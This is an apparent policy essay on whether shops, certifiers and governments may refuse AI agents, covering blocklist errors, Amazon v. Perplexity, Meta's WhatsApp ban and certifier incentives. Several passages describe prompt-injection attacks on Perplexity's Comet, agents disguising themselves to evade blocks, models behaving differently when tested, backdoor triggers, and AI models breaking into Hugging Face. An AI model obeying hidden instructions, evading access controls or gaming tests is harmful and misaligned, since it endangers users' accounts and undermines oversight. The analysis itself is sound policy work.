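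Wrongful listing has been hardest on small senders. A large email company has staff to deal with list-keepers, and if a server rejected all of the company's mail, the server's users would soon complain to its operator. Someone who runs a mail server for a small club has neither advantage, and may inherit an IP address that a spammer used or share a hosting company with a spammer. The UCEPROTECT blocklist can include a whole range of a hosting company's addresses when enough of them send spam, and its operators charge for faster removal. Many small organisations have stopped running their own servers and moved to a large provider, though cost and convenience were also major reasons.

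Blocklists can also fail all at once. ORDB, which had closed in 2006, began returning "listed" for every query in March 2008. Mail servers whose owners had forgotten to remove ORDB from their settings started rejecting all incoming mail.

A shared list of unsafe agents would appeal to small shops and endanger small developers in the same way. It would also be harder to keep accurate. Spam is easy to recognise once it arrives, but an agent's bad purchase may be the fault of the customer, the developer or the shop. Listing an assistant used by millions of people would also affect all of them.

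### 90 unsafe agents and 495 safe ones

Wrongful refusals can outnumber correct ones even when a test is quite good. The following numbers are an illustration, not measurements.

Suppose 10,000 agents try to connect to the grocer and 100 of them (1%) are unsafe. A test catches 90% of the unsafe agents and wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones.

| | Refused | Admitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
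| Safe agents | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The grocer turns away 585 agents, and only about 15% of them are unsafe. Safe agents are so much more common that wrongly refusing a small fraction of them produces more refusals than correctly refusing most of the unsafe ones. Even so, the test reduces the share of unsafe agents among those admitted from 1% to about 0.1%.

The outcome depends heavily on how common unsafe agents are. If they made up 10% of the total, the same test would stop 900 of them and wrongly refuse 450 safe ones. If they made up 0.1%, it would stop nine and wrongly refuse about 500. Nobody has a good estimate of the real share. The error rate may also be higher than 5%, since existing bot detection did worse in the University of Bamberg study.

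Let *H* be the average harm from admitting an unsafe agent and *L* the average loss from refusing a safe one. The test is worth using if:

90 × *H* > 495 × *L*, or equivalently *H* > 5.5 × *L*

At the checkout, an unsafe agent might cost the grocer £200 in goods bought with a stolen card, while a lost order costs £8 in profit. The test prevents £18,000 of harm and costs £3,960 in lost profit, so the grocer should use it. On a public page of opening hours, an unsafe agent might cost 10p in extra traffic, and a lost visitor might cost 5p. The test would prevent £9 of harm and cost £24.75, so the grocer would do better to leave the page open.

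This calculation counts only the grocer's losses. A blind customer who can't shop without her AI assistant loses far more than £8 when the grocer refuses it. The errors may also be spread unevenly. If the test fails agents with unusual software, every shop that uses it will refuse the same people each time.

At the checkout, it would be better for the grocer to hold the orders from all 585 and ask each customer to confirm on her phone than to refuse them. Most of the 495 would get through after a short delay. A card thief who had opened his own account could also confirm his order, so the grocer might ask the bank to check with the cardholder instead. On a public page, there is nobody to ask, but much less is at stake.

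### Agents that never ask to come in

The example assumes that unsafe agents take the test, but those that could do the most damage may not. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 didn't request access. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer can remove its safeguards, make it identify itself as an ordinary browser and have it click through a shop like a person. A rule that refuses uncertified agents won't stop it, because the shop doesn't know it is an agent. According to this objection, refusal mostly inconveniences agents that identify themselves honestly.

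The objection holds for rules that apply only to declared agents, but it is weaker against rules that limit what any unidentified visitor can do. If a shop lets a new account place only one small order until its first payment clears, the limit applies to a disguised agent whether or not the shop recognises it. However, such limits also restrict ordinary people.

Refusal can also make an attack more expensive. Suppose a disguised agent has a 10% chance of passing the grocer's checks and has to use a new identity after each failure. It will need 10 identities on average to get in once. If each one costs £2 in phone numbers and email accounts, getting in costs £20. More generally, when an identity costs *k* and the checks catch a fraction *d* of attempts, the average cost of getting in is:

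*k* / (1 − *d*)

At a cost of £20, posting a spam comment that earns a penny makes no sense, but using a stolen card to buy £200 of goods or stealing a company's data still does. Refusal is therefore most effective against low-value abuse on a large scale, and least effective against a determined attacker with a valuable target. The £20 is an average that assumes each attempt is independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will pay less, which is why Cloudflare wants to make its responses harder to predict and run checks throughout a visit.

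An agent that poses as a person puts itself at a disadvantage. It has to click at human speed and avoid the faster tools that a shop offers to declared agents. It also can't build a good record if it keeps changing its name. These disadvantages grow as shops offer more to agents that identify themselves, so admitting honest agents on good terms may discourage concealment as much as refusing the others does.

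### Do developers make safer agents?

The race to the top described by Chan and colleagues depends on developers responding to refusal by improving their agents. Nobody has measured whether refusal leads developers to do more safety work. There are no published comparisons of agents before and after a platform refused them, and no counts of safety fixes made to regain access.

The nearest evidence from AI concerns permission to use websites' content. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that, from 15 September, it would block crawlers that gather data for both search and AI training on any site that had chosen to block AI training. That would have included Google's and Microsoft's main crawlers. According to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*, Cloudflare said it hoped the change would encourage companies to use separate crawlers for search, agents and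 training.

On the day the block was due to start, Cloudflare dropped it and announced an "Accountable" label for mixed crawlers, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft (*Have it both ways*, 2026). Websites could stay in search results while telling these crawlers not to use their pages for training. Google and Apple already honoured such requests, according to Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026). Microsoft plans to have Bing honour the new robots.txt rule from early 2027, according to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026).

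So one large company, Microsoft, promised to change shortly after Cloudflare threatened refusal, but it may have planned the change anyway and has yet to carry it out. The companies also kept their mixed crawlers, and Cloudflare withdrew its threat. About 17% of sites on Cloudflare's network block AI training but fewer than 1% block search, so most of the sites that would have refused Googlebot under the plan stood to lose a good deal of search traffic.

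Email is a more encouraging case. In February 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to prove which domain their mail came from and to make unsubscribing easy. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% that year. Senders had known for a decade how to authenticate their mail, but many did it only when two companies they couldn't avoid threatened to reject it. Authentication is routine to set up, though, while making an assistant resist hidden instructions is a research problem, and a developer that fails at it may already be trying as hard as it can.

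Researchers could use Google's certification scheme for Android to measure how the threat of refusal affects agents' safety. From May 2027, developers will need a certificate to use some features on Android but not on desktop computers. Researchers could send the same set of malicious invitations to each developer's Android and desktop assistants, before and after the scheme starts. If only the Android versions improved, developers would have done only what the certificate required. If both versions improved more than assistants from companies that never applied, that would be the first real evidence that the threat of refusal makes agents safer.

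## May a website lawfully shut out a user's agent? The US cases

When a website blocks an agent, the developer can make the agent safer or get round the block. If the developer gets round it, the website may sue, and US law treats that lawsuit very differently from the block itself.

A US online shop can generally block an AI assistant without anyone's permission, and the assistant's developer usually has no right to access the site. But if the developer gets around the block, the shop must show that the developer broke a law before it can win damages or a court order. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the resulting ruling as the first by a federal appeals court on how the CFAA applies to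 AI agents.

### How Comet shops, and what Amazon alleged

Comet, Perplexity's browser, runs on the customer's computer. When she asks its assistant to find oat milk on Amazon, the assistant sends a screenshot of the page, or a copy of its code, to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back an instruction, such as which product to click on. The assistant carries it out in her browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

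Perplexity told the court that it encrypts the screenshots and deletes them within 30 days. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

The two companies had already argued about an earlier product. In November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Amazon's lawyer says in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. The following August, Amazon found Comet shopping in customers' accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours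 Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it.

Amazon also said that Comet was unsafe. In his letter, Kaba objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect passwords and payment details but disclaim responsibility for their security. The letter cites published security research on Comet, including an attack in which a single click could make the assistant steal data. In another test, Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious website and prompted its user for her bank login.

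Those are serious faults, but the phishing attack started in an email, so keeping Comet out of Amazon wouldn't have prevented it. Amazon's stronger point is that an attacker who takes over an assistant may also be able to use any account the assistant is logged in to. The letter mixes this with commercial complaints, such as that Comet might miss the best price and didn't offer to add products to an existing delivery.

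Perplexity answered with a blog post called "Bullying Is Not Innovation".

### The hacking law and the March injunction

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) lets a company sue someone who intentionally accesses its computers without authorisation, or exceeds the access it authorised, and obtains information. The company must also have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The same words define a crime, so a judge who reads them broadly in a commercial dispute also widens what prosecutors can charge. Amazon added a claim under California's equivalent law.

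Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power ran a website that brought together people's social media accounts, and Facebook users gave it their logins. Facebook told Power to stop and tried to block it, but Power carried on. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the users' permission was no longer enough once Facebook had withdrawn its own. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this rule to AI agents before Amazon's case.

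On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. She had indicated that it was a close call. By 17 March the Ninth Circuit had paused the order during Perplexity's appeal, according to Weld's *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping* (2026).

Two other rulings supported a narrower reading of the law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to search a licence plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles had not accessed them without authorisation.

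Neither case settled the dispute over Comet. Amazon customers' accounts are behind a login, unlike the profiles hiQ collected. The police sergeant ran his search himself, so the court did not have to decide who accessed the database. Even in *Power Ventures*, the judges assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook and mostly analyzed whether it had permission.

### The ruling of 4 August

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The three judges agreed that Amazon was unlikely to win, because Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

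The judges found that Perplexity's servers did not communicate with Amazon's, and that the customer, not Perplexity, was using the assistant to get in. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes a passage describing the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not, by themselves, amount to entering Amazon's servers.

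The second step is open to challenge, because the assistant not being a person doesn't settle who was using it. The customer chose the task, and Perplexity's servers determined the steps. Perplexity compared the assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address at checkout, while Amazon pointed out that Perplexity had itself likened it to an efficient human shopper. The judges did not choose between these comparisons, according to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

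The judges relied partly on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity's access to Amazon were a federal crime, a customer who sent the assistant there might be helping to commit it, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress had intended this. The California claim also failed. That state's law defines access more broadly, but it still applies only to a person who accesses the computer or causes it to be accessed.

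The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether it might be liable under other laws. The judges also did not rule on Comet's use of Chrome's name, which no longer mattered once they had found that Perplexity wasn't the one accessing the site. They assessed only Amazon's chances of success on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to Judge Chesney.

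### An agent on its maker's servers

Many agents don't work like Comet. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer. If the grocery customer sends such an agent to a shop, the shop receives requests from the developer's machine, so the first step of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning doesn't protect the developer.

The judges did not decide whether a developer with more control over its agent could be the one accessing the website. If so, *Power Ventures* would become relevant again, and the customer's permission might have no legal effect once the shop had objected. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) therefore advises that designs in which the user's own device contacts the website carry less risk.

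An older case also suggests that developers can be liable for what their customers do with their software. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software, but RMG routed their requests through different network addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal grounds. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what each developer does to help its users, which will make rulings less consistent and cases more expensive to fight.

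It would be odd for liability under the hacking law to depend on where the software runs. Two assistants could then place the same order for the same customer, with her login and at her request, but only one developer would risk liability. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes that authorization depend on whose task the agent was performing. An agent performing the customer's task would have her right to access the site, whichever computer it ran on. The developer would lose that protection if it used her session for its own purposes.

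Suppose the assistant opens the customer's past orders so that it can repeat last week's, as she asked. If it also copies 5,000 prices for a comparison service that its developer sells, it is doing that for the developer. The shop can see both sets of requests but not the customer's instructions, and a customer who wanted the cheapest basket might have good reason to check many prices. Wu accepts that the shop would often need the developer's records to prove its case.

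Wu finds some support in *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini had used automated tools, against Oracle's terms, to download support files for Oracle's customers. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate California's computer law, because the customers were entitled to the files. Under state law, that reasoning could help an agent that runs on its maker's servers, but it doesn't settle the federal question.

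### Amazon's new complaint and the Muse block

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. This could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depended on what those servers did. But Amazon will have to explain why its own expert had accepted that the servers made no direct requests to Amazon.

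The evening before, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon told customers who sent Muse to the store that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions of use they had agreed to. Constantin says both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law.

Amazon said it blocked Muse because Meta had never told it that Muse would use the store, Muse did not identify itself, and Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details. It also accused Muse of scraping account data and showing people products without considering their shopping history.

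When it launched Muse, Meta had said that the agent "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods", because they go into secure storage and the agent can use them without seeing them. Both companies could be right, since Amazon is complaining about storage and Meta is describing what the agent can see. Meta's design should make it harder for a hidden instruction to get the agent to reveal a password. However, a tricked agent could still place an order in an account it was already using, and the stored passwords could still attract thieves. An independent security audit could settle much of this, whereas the complaint about shopping history is commercial.

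Amazon compared Muse to a food delivery app, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision on whether to take part. The comparison helps Amazon less than it seems to, because delivery apps used to list restaurants without their agreement, and California passed a law in 2020 requiring apps to get it first. That law does not cover shopping agents, though legislators could impose a similar duty on them.

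Wu notes that Amazon's own agent, "Buy for Me", completes purchases on other retailers' websites, so if any website could bring a hacking claim over an unwanted agent, those retailers could bring one against Amazon.

### What a shop can still do

The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Contract claims can succeed where claims under the hacking law fail. hiQ won in the appeals court, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. The case ended in 2022 with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

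hiQ both broke the agreement and collected the data, but with Comet, the obvious person to sue for breaking Amazon's terms is the customer. HaystackID, which handles electronic evidence for lawsuits, cites Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who compared suing these customers to what record companies once did to theirs. Amazon's terms also let it close the accounts of people who use forbidden agents, though it would then lose their orders. Wu found no sign in the court record that Amazon had closed the account of anyone using Comet.

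Proof could also be difficult. If the customer denies telling the assistant to do something, much of the evidence may be on the AI company's servers, subject to its rules for deleting old data. HaystackID explains that the shop would probably need a subpoena if the AI company wasn't part of the lawsuit, and that a federal privacy law might prevent the AI company from handing over the content of the customer's conversations.

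The shop could instead accuse the developer of tortious interference, meaning that it encouraged customers to break their contracts. The Ninth Circuit did not rule on this or any other tort claim. Goldman warns that giving such terms too much force could get people into legal trouble for visiting a website without first checking which software it permits. He also expects website operators to claim more control than they need to fend off attacks.

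The shop could also sue for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case the shop's servers. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered a price comparison company to stop sending eBay about 100,000 automated requests a day. These were at most about 1.5% of eBay's traffic, but the judge worried about the load if other companies did the same.

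California's Supreme Court made such trespass claims harder to win in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel's staff, and the court held that this was not trespass because it had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. An assistant that places one grocery order probably uses about as much of a server's capacity as the customer would by hand. Trespass therefore suits a shop that agents are overloading, but is a poor fit for one that objects to a single assistant because someone might trick it.

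Technical blocking is quicker than a lawsuit, but Amazon's first barrier lasted less than a day. An agent that uses the customer's browser and login is hard to recognise, so Amazon wanted Comet to identify itself in its user-agent string.

A shop might also argue that a developer who evades a block breaks the law against circumventing technical protection for copyrighted works. Wilson Sonsini lists this among the questions the court left open. Product pages contain copyrighted text and photographs, but a logged-in customer may already look at them, so the shop would have to show that a ban on her choice of assistant is the kind of protection that law covers. Wu makes a similar point about hacking law. Amazon still let the customer into her own account and objected only to the tool she used there, and *Van Buren* did not settle which restrictions of this sort count as barriers to access.

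### When a refusal could break antitrust law

US antitrust law usually lets a company choose whom to deal with. The Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company has this freedom as long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years offered a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. The larger company ended the arrangement, then refused to sell its competitor lift tickets even at full retail price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described that case as at or near the outer boundary of liability. It warned that judges who force companies to share must set the price and other terms, which they are badly placed to do.

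In *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020), the Ninth Circuit set out three conditions for the exception. The company must have ended a voluntary and profitable arrangement. Its only conceivable purpose in doing so must have been to give up short-term gains to earn more later by excluding competition. And the company must already sell the product to other, similar customers. The developer would also have to prove that the company had monopoly power in some market, which an ordinary grocer doesn't have.

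Perplexity would struggle to meet these conditions against Amazon. The only earlier arrangement described in Kaba's letter was a promise to stay out, and Amazon can point to security as another purpose. A developer would have a better case if a dominant shop had given the developer's assistant paid access for years, then cut it off on the day the shop launched its own. Even a general policy of refusing competitors may be lawful. In 2021 a federal judge held that Facebook's general policy of denying competing apps access to its interfaces did not by itself break antitrust law. The EU's rules for gatekeepers are much stricter.

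Companies take a bigger legal risk when they agree to refuse assistants than when each refuses alone. A grocer that doesn't want to be the only one requiring certificates might agree with competing grocers that none of them will serve uncertified assistants. Depending on the details, a court might condemn such an agreement outright or weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

Safety is a limited defence here. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price and argued that competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Grocers would have a stronger defence if they argued that a certificate helps customers choose among competing assistants, and had an independent body test every assistant in the same way.

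That body would also need fair procedures. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a safety code for electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law could apply to this conduct. A company could face the same kind of claim if it manipulated a vote on the standard used to test assistants that compete with its own.

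### What the judges heard about safety

The Ninth Circuit considered whether Comet was dangerous only to decide whether Amazon would suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) reports that the judges found Amazon's evidence of cybersecurity risk limited, and HaystackID adds that Amazon's expert could not fully replicate the risks Amazon claimed. The judges also thought that if the assistant made shopping worse, customers would blame it rather than Amazon.

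The judges found that Amazon had not shown enough harm to itself at an early stage of the lawsuit. They did not find that Comet was safe. The people most at risk from a hijacked assistant are its users, who were not parties to the case. Amazon could have brought stronger evidence by copying its store, putting hidden instructions on some of the product pages, and counting how often the current version of Comet followed them. Running the same test on Amazon's own assistant, Rufus, would have shown whether Comet was unusually dangerous.

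Even a perfect demonstration would not have made Perplexity the one accessing Amazon's servers. The hacking claim depends more on where an agent runs than on what it does. A developer faces the least risk under that law if its agent runs entirely on the customer's computer, where no company monitors it. A careful developer that runs its agent on its own servers, where it can watch for attacks and stop them, takes a greater legal risk.

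Contract claims may not produce evidence about an agent's safety either. Amazon's conditions of use require all agents to identify themselves, whether or not they are safe, so Amazon could win on that ground without proving that Comet endangered any customer.

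## Who should decide which agents are refused?

In the Amazon case, Amazon had already decided which agents to allow in its store, and the court considered only whether a hacking law would help enforce that decision. Other bodies could make this decision instead. An independent certifier could test agents on behalf of many platforms, or a government could order an agent or its underlying model off the market.

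| | Platform | Independent certifier | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows | What the agent does on its own service, often within minutes | How the agent did in tests, and perhaps design details that the developer keeps secret | Incidents at many companies, and sometimes secret intelligence |
| What it gains by refusing | Less fraud, and less competition for its own assistant | A reputation for strictness, at the risk of losing a paying customer | Public safety, but also political credit and protection for domestic companies |
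| Who can appeal | Whoever the platform allows, unless competition law applies | The developer, to the certifier and perhaps to the body that supervises it | The developer, to a court, though judges often defer to governments on national security |

The platform usually has the best information, but if it offers its own assistant, it also has the most obvious conflict of interest. Browser makers had less to gain commercially when they stopped trusting DigiNotar and Symantec. Meta's attempt to remove other companies' assistants from WhatsApp shows how hard it can be to separate a platform's technical reasons from its commercial ones.

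### Meta's ban on other assistants in WhatsApp

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. An airline might use it to answer passengers' questions. AI developers also used it to let people message ChatGPT or smaller assistants such as Luzia. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, is part of the app.

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed the terms so that general-purpose assistants could no longer use the interface. The ban applied immediately to new ones and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. The airline could keep its chatbot, because AI was not the main thing it offered. Gomes (2026), in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, quotes the new terms, under which Meta would decide "in its sole discretion" who counted as an AI provider and whether AI was their main product. (Carlos Jacques Vieira Gomes is a commissioner at CADE, Brazil's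 competition authority.)

Meta told CADE that it had built the interface for ordinary businesses and that chatbots were overloading it. Meta cited three outages and said that chatbot users needed constant support that WhatsApp's business service was not prepared to give.

Meta also complained about money. It charges businesses for marketing messages, transaction messages and login codes. But when a customer writes to a business, the business can reply for free for 24 hours, and each new message from the customer restarts the 24 hours. Meta offers this because it expects the business to send paid messages too. An assistant does little except reply, so it could handle a huge number of conversations for free. The complaint seems fair, but Meta could have dealt with it by setting a price or limiting volume.

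### How Italy, Brazil and the EU responded

Italy's competition authority acted first. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on 24 December 2025 it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms. According to the authority's *A576* (2025), the terms completely excluded Meta AI's competitors and could do serious and irreparable harm before the investigation ended.

Meta exempted users with Italian phone numbers from the ban, then announced that it would charge the assistants' developers. Gomes, relying on press reports, puts the charge at about five euro cents a message. At that rate, a developer whose assistant sent each user 20 replies a day would pay €365 per user per year, more than many AI subscriptions bring in.

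In Brazil, Luzia and another startup, Zapia, complained to CADE in November 2025. CADE's investigators suspended the terms on 12 January 2026, three days before the deadline, and set a fine of 250,000 reais for each day Meta disobeyed. A federal court put their order on hold, then reversed itself on 3 March. The next day CADE's tribunal unanimously upheld the order and found that excluding every outside assistant would be disproportionate.

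None of Meta's reasons persuaded Gomes, who wrote the leading opinion. Meta had encouraged AI developers to use WhatsApp. It had listed three outages without offering technical evidence that chatbots caused them. It had let the chatbots stay for three more months, which made little sense if they were about to damage the service. Nobody had reported any harm to WhatsApp in Italy since the authority there intervened.

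A platform that gives developers notice before removing their agents weakens its own claim that the agents are dangerous, but removing them overnight treats the developers badly. The lack of evidence about the outages is a better reason to doubt Meta than the three months' notice, because Meta had the server records and could have produced them.

Meta then tried charging in Brazil as well, by classifying the assistants' replies as marketing messages. It argued that CADE's order did not prohibit fees and that its fee was reasonable. In April CADE ruled that the charge broke the order, because a high enough price can exclude a competitor as effectively as a ban. CADE kept the daily fine in place until Meta fully complied.

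The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February that it might intervene before finishing it. On 4 March Meta let competing assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. Neither offer satisfied the Commission, which on 9 June gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before 15 October.

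In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the European Commission took the preliminary view that Meta had abused a dominant position and that the fee was in practice equivalent to the ban. Teresa Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that Meta had given "no convincing justification" for its changes. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys it, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover.

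The Commission published its full reasons on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, it rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

Meta appealed in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. Meta objects that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" can now use a paid product for free while European businesses bear the cost, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The objection is partly convincing, because free access helps OpenAI as well as small companies like Luzia. No authority has decided what price would be fair, though Gomes asked CADE's investigators to study the question.

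The legal reasoning could also discourage other platforms from opening up. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants* explains that EU competition law is stricter with a dominant company that withdraws access than with one that never gave it. If the company never gave access, competitors generally have to show that the access is indispensable. A company that plans to launch its own assistant might therefore keep its interface closed from the start. The Digital Markets Act deals with this for phone operating systems, but Steptoe notes that none of the Act's duties properly fitted the WhatsApp dispute.

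### Capacity, price and danger

Nobody has proved that Meta's technical reasons were a pretext. The findings in all three places are preliminary, and the EU's General Court may disagree with the Commission. In 2001 the Court suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health, and the Commission later withdrew it.

Meta's conduct does look suspicious, though. It said that its systems could not cope with AI assistants, kept its own assistant in the app, and then admitted any competitor that would pay. A fee can reduce demand and pay for more servers, so charging one is compatible with a real shortage of capacity. But a fee that covered the cost of handling the messages would have solved that problem, and Meta's was so high, according to Ribera, that competitors could not afford to stay. (Meta was on the other side in September, when Amazon blocked its agent Muse for a similar mixture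 of security and commercial reasons.)

The dispute was about capacity and price, so it is a poor guide to what should happen when a platform says an assistant is dangerous. Suppose Meta had found that assistants were obeying instructions hidden in forwarded messages. The authorities could still have asked whether Meta AI passed the same test and whether a narrower restriction would do. But a few months without incident in Italy would have been weak evidence of safety, because a security fault, unlike a server overload, may do no visible harm until an attacker finds it.

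Gomes addressed this question briefly. He wrote that access to WhatsApp should not be a "blank check" for AI companies to ignore other laws, and recommended that CADE's investigators check the chatbots' legal compliance and ethical standards. Neither point affected the interim order.

### Who pays the certifier?

A certifier with no assistant of its own has no competitor to exclude, but it still has a conflict of interest because the developer usually pays for the certificate and chooses whom to pay. A certifier that fails too many agents will lose business to a more lenient one. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

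Large developers can also influence a certifier without asking for a favour. A certifier that gets a third of its income from one developer will be reluctant to fail that developer's agent. The certifier's most knowledgeable staff may have come from AI companies and may hope to return. An established developer may also welcome expensive tests that its smaller competitors can't afford.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment they ran with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, covering 473 factories. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central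 fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an assistant can resist hidden instructions. But the same arrangement would suit agents. Developers could pay into a fund, a supervising body could assign each developer a certifier, and a second certifier could repeat a sample of the tests.

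The supervising body would also accredit certifiers, checking that they are competent and impartial and withdrawing recognition from any that aren't. This helps, but an accredited certifier can still miss a great deal. The German company TÜV Rheinland had official recognition when it approved the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that was secretly using industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, TÜV visited the factory eight times in ten years, always with notice, and never inspected the business records or had the implants tested. A company can prepare for an announced visit, much as a model can change its behaviour when it recognises a test.

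The Court held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, but must act if it has evidence that a product may not meet the requirements. It left compensation to national law. After years of conflicting rulings, French courts ordered TÜV to compensate thousands of women.

Liability of this kind gives certifiers a reason to test more carefully, but it works only if they can pay the damages. Suppose a certifier charges £20,000 to test an assistant and misses a fault that costs 50,000 customers £100 each. The harm totals £5 million, or 250 times the fee, so the certifier would need insurance. Liability can also make a certifier too cautious. If it has to compensate the customers of agents it wrongly passes, but owes nothing to developers whose agents it wrongly fails, it will fail every borderline case.

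### When the state refuses a model

A government can demand documents that a developer would never show to a shop, and can combine incident reports from many companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power under the EU's AI Act to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission can first hold talks with the provider and accept binding commitments. The provider can respond before a decision and challenge it in court afterwards.

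These powers apply to the model, so they are far less targeted than a shop's refusal of one assistant. If the Commission restricts a model, it affects every assistant built on that model, including those whose developers have added good safeguards. That could be right when the model itself has a fault that developers can't fix, such as a planted behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, but it would be excessive if one developer had written careless instructions for its assistant. Restricting an open-weight model also does little about the copies that people have already downloaded.

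Governments may also refuse agents for bad reasons, such as protecting domestic companies, putting pressure on another country or looking decisive after an incident. These motives are hardest to distinguish from safety concerns when a government excludes models by country of origin.

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendation does not have the force of law. According to The Record, the chairs called American companies' growing use of these models a security risk, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

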